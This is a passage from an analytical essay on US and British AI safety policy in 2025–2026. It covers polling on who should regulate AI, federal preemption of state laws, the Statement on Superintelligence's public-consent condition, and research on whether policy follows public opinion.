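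Public support can't be the only reason for this outcome, because the Senate was far more united than the voters were. Forty state attorneys general and many Republican governors had also objected to losing their powers. The poll also doesn't show that voters were thinking of extinction. Common Sense Media campaigns on children's safety, and 70 percent of its respondents said that Congress should not block state rules, because doing so could weaken protections for children online.

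Opinion about which level of government should regulate AI depends heavily on the question asked. In the Chamber's California poll, 51 percent thought the federal government was best placed to set AI policy and 25 percent preferred the states. A month later, in the joint poll, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, while 34 percent wanted to leave it to the federal government. Common Sense Media found that 73 percent wanted both levels of government to regulate AI. The same person could give all three answers if they preferred a federal law, wanted California to act until there was one, and wanted both to keep regulating afterwards.

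The defeat in the Senate didn't end the campaign. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reports that Republicans in Congress were circulating similar language by November. The administration then tried routes that didn't need a vote in Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) gives the sequence:

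- In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money.
- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

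Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, answered that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. No court had ruled on the question by late November. But in May, while Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's law, the state replaced it with a weaker one. An administration can evidently change state policy without winning a vote or a lawsuit.

In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a compromise that would override some state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan called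 for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

The difference affects bills that voters support. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations* (2026) reports that Massachusetts voters generally supported nine measures then before the state legislature. One would make companies report urgent safety problems within 24 hours, and another would fine them up to $1 million per violation. The FRONTIER Act's restriction would probably cover a rule on reporting incidents, but such a rule could survive under Trahan's version. The next Congress will decide, and Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026).

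### Public consent in the Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that this will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

Someone who cites a poll uses the public's present opinion as evidence for a policy. The statement would instead make public agreement a condition for lifting the prohibition, which would stay in force if opinion was evenly split or if nobody had asked the public. Developers would have to persuade the public as well as the scientists, which is an unusually heavy burden of proof. The moral case for this condition is that superintelligence would put everyone at risk, so it should require the public's consent. Similarly, a surgeon may not operate on a competent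 patient who refuses, even if every other surgeon recommends the operation.

The Future of Life Institute also published the survey that produced the widely quoted 64 percent figure, and wrote that the results show "a clear mandate" to advance cautiously and involve trusted scientific institutions. Few people would object to doing so, but it is a much weaker policy than a prohibition.

The survey also gives a rough idea of whether the public would ever support developing superhuman AI. If scientists agreed that it was safe, and everyone who wanted confirmation of safety first trusted them, support would be at least 50 percent. It would be 66 percent if the people with intermediate views also agreed. The statement doesn't define "strong" support, so it's unclear whether either figure would qualify. A threshold of 75 percent could be met only if some of the people who now say "never" changed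 their minds.

Critics can object that the statement's condition for ending the prohibition, strong public support, is too vague to put into a law. It doesn't specify how much support is enough, how to measure it or whose support counts, although the risk would fall on people in every country. Companies could also try to win consent through advertising, or AI systems could become persuasive enough to produce it. A healthy majority could make patients wait for cures that a superintelligence might discover. The statement also doesn't require strong public support for starting the prohibition.

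Defenders of the prohibition can reply that a legislature could fill in the details. Finland, for instance, does not allow a nuclear waste repository without the consent of the municipality where it would be built, and the council of Eurajoki voted in 2000 to accept one. Getting consent globally would be much harder, because humanity has no council that could vote on its behalf. Defenders can also argue that the asymmetry is justified because people can lift a prohibition later but can't undo an extinction. So far, the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has not adopted the prohibition.

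### American and British leaders in autumn 2026

Heads of government can also endorse the goal before agreeing to any measure. But on 14 September 2026, President Trump seemed to reject even the premise. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that he dismissed the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" as a hoax. He was responding to calls from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk for more government oversight. Trump said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

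Trump denied that the danger existed but did not dispute that people should want to avoid it. He even took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. An appeal to common ground would not have moved him, because he would have agreed with the goal and said that it needed no new measures. Someone who wanted to change his mind had to argue that the danger was real.

Less than two months later, after his party's losses in the midterm elections, Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he didn't mind guardrails. According to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), he was also open to working with Democrats on safeguards, but did not want rules that would put the United States far behind China. He named no specific safeguards. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg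 reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Trump's softer tone has several possible explanations. A campaigner might credit public opinion, and the timing fits, but Trump will also need Democratic votes to pass anything from January, and he had been hearing from the heads of AI companies for weeks. Polls showed wide support for guardrails long before September, when he was calling the danger a hoax, so public support alone may not explain the change.

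The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, began with the goal that humans always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that he told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that nations must rally behind this principle. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to reach an agreement in 2027. The article also mentions a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

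Given that warning, a government that took "always" literally might have to ban companies from building such systems. Burnham has not proposed such a ban. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill.

Past treaties give reasons for both hope and doubt that agreeing on a goal will lead to effective rules. In 1985, governments agreed in Vienna to protect the ozone layer without agreeing to limit any chemical, and two years later they adopted binding limits in Montreal. In 1992, they agreed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer fairly cheaply, whereas replacing fossil fuels meant rebuilding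 much of the economy. An agreement to keep humans in control of AI may therefore lead to strict rules if they are cheap to follow, but perhaps not if they require giving up the most capable systems.

### Whether policy follows opinion

Political scientists disagree about how often governments do what the public wants. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people richer than 90 percent of the population, recorded which interest groups supported or opposed it, and checked whether the government adopted it within about four years. After accounting for the positions of the rich and of interest groups, they found that the opinions of people with middle incomes made almost no difference to whether a proposal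 was adopted.

Even when about 80 percent of the public wanted a change, the US government made it only about 43 percent of the time. This is partly because any change is difficult when a bill has to get past both chambers of Congress, the president and sometimes the courts.

Critics have challenged the finding about ordinary citizens. Middle-income and rich Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that, for this reason, Gilens and Page's method can badly underestimate the influence of the middle. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in the same data that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine in ten proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. Gilens and Page had anticipated part of this objection, writing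 that ordinary people often get what they want, but only because the rich happen to want it too.

For AI safety, the difficulty of changing policy may matter more than the division between rich and middle-income voters. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, well-paid professionals favoured safety less strongly than other people, but they did not oppose it. The difficulty of changing policy hurts whoever wants something new. It helped the opponents of SB 1047, who needed only one veto. It also helped the states, because overriding their laws would have been a policy change too.

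Salience also matters. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion with policy on 39 issues across the American states. Policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time, but more often on issues that got a lot of attention. AI has mostly lacked this advantage, since few voters rank it among their main concerns. In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 38 percent of Californians said they would be more likely to vote for a representative who supported SB 1047 and 16 percent said less likely, but 47 percent said it would make no difference. A governor could veto the bill without much fear of losing the next election over it.

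Events in Congress fit this pattern. In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that more lawmakers were willing to regulate AI development, but that regulation might take a while. Later that month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" one on the electricity costs of data centres, an issue connected to the bills voters see every month.

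Lobbyists can have more influence when few voters are paying attention. Three California members of Congress who urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 had received about $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and other software firms, including their employees, by The American Prospect's count. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist with ties to Newsom. This doesn't prove that money decided the outcome. The three represent parts of Silicon Valley, so they had reason to listen to its companies even without donations, and the bill's supporters were lobbying too. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the side with more resources was hardly more likely to win. On most issues nothing changed, which benefited those who preferred the status quo.

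### Conflict behind a shared goal

Some people object that talk of a shared goal hides a conflict of interests. A pause would cost an AI company's shareholders far more than it would cost a retired teacher. A treaty that left a few governments in charge of the most powerful systems would keep humans in control but give most countries no say. If a campaigner says that everyone wants the same thing, people who would lose from a policy may seem unreasonable for opposing it. Politicians can also endorse the goal instead of acting on it. Trump, Burnham and the heads of all the leading AI companies can support human control without giving anything up.

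Others answer that naming the goal can expose the conflict if someone then asks each side how it would pursue that goal. The Chamber's letter called safety efforts critical, so a legislator could fairly ask the Chamber which safety rules it would accept. Newsom said that California could not wait for a catastrophe, so he had to offer an alternative, and a year later he signed one. Without the shared premise, he could have said that there was no problem.

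It also helps to separate disagreements about how to regulate from mistakes about what a proposal contains. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that some of the disagreement over SB 1047 came from different philosophies of regulation, and some from misdescriptions of its text. Reading the bill would have cleared up whether it applied to small startups, but it would not have settled whether to trust companies to manage their own risks.

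### Technical questions and public judgement

Another objection is that polls can't settle technical questions. Newsom rejected SB 1047 because he doubted that a model's size and cost were good measures of its danger. In AIPI's July poll, 60 percent of respondents thought the bill was "just right" in how aggressively it regulated AI, but they couldn't tell from a one-paragraph description whether a $100 million threshold would cover the dangerous models. If Newsom was right about the threshold, the bill was a poor one however many people supported it.

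The usual reply is that experts have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable or who should bear it. In the joint poll, 54 percent of respondents worried more about bad actors using AI and 31 percent about the concentration of power in large technology companies. Knowing how a model works doesn't settle which of these matters more. The public could decide how safe a system has to be, and specialists could judge whether it meets that standard. Many people seem to want this arrangement. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the path of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first and national government agencies a close second.

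The two kinds of question are hard to separate when evidence is thin, because someone still has to decide what to do in the meantime. Newsom wanted any rules to rest on "empirical evidence and science", but Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence can prevent people from ever getting it. Companies hold much of the information about their systems and have little reason to publish anything embarrassing. There is also no record of an unprecedented danger until it happens. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, all its flights had ended safely, which helped engineers to discount the warnings.

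Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. That history is a reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Industries have also used much the same words to resist rules that were unnecessary. Casper and colleagues make a stronger argument for laws that produce evidence, such as requirements that companies be more open about their risks. Such laws impose a fairly small burden if the danger turns out to be small, so people who disagree about its size could all accept them. The FRONTIER Act would restrict the states in three areas that produce such evidence: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. If it passes without Trahan's floor, federal rules will largely determine how much anyone outside the companies can find out.
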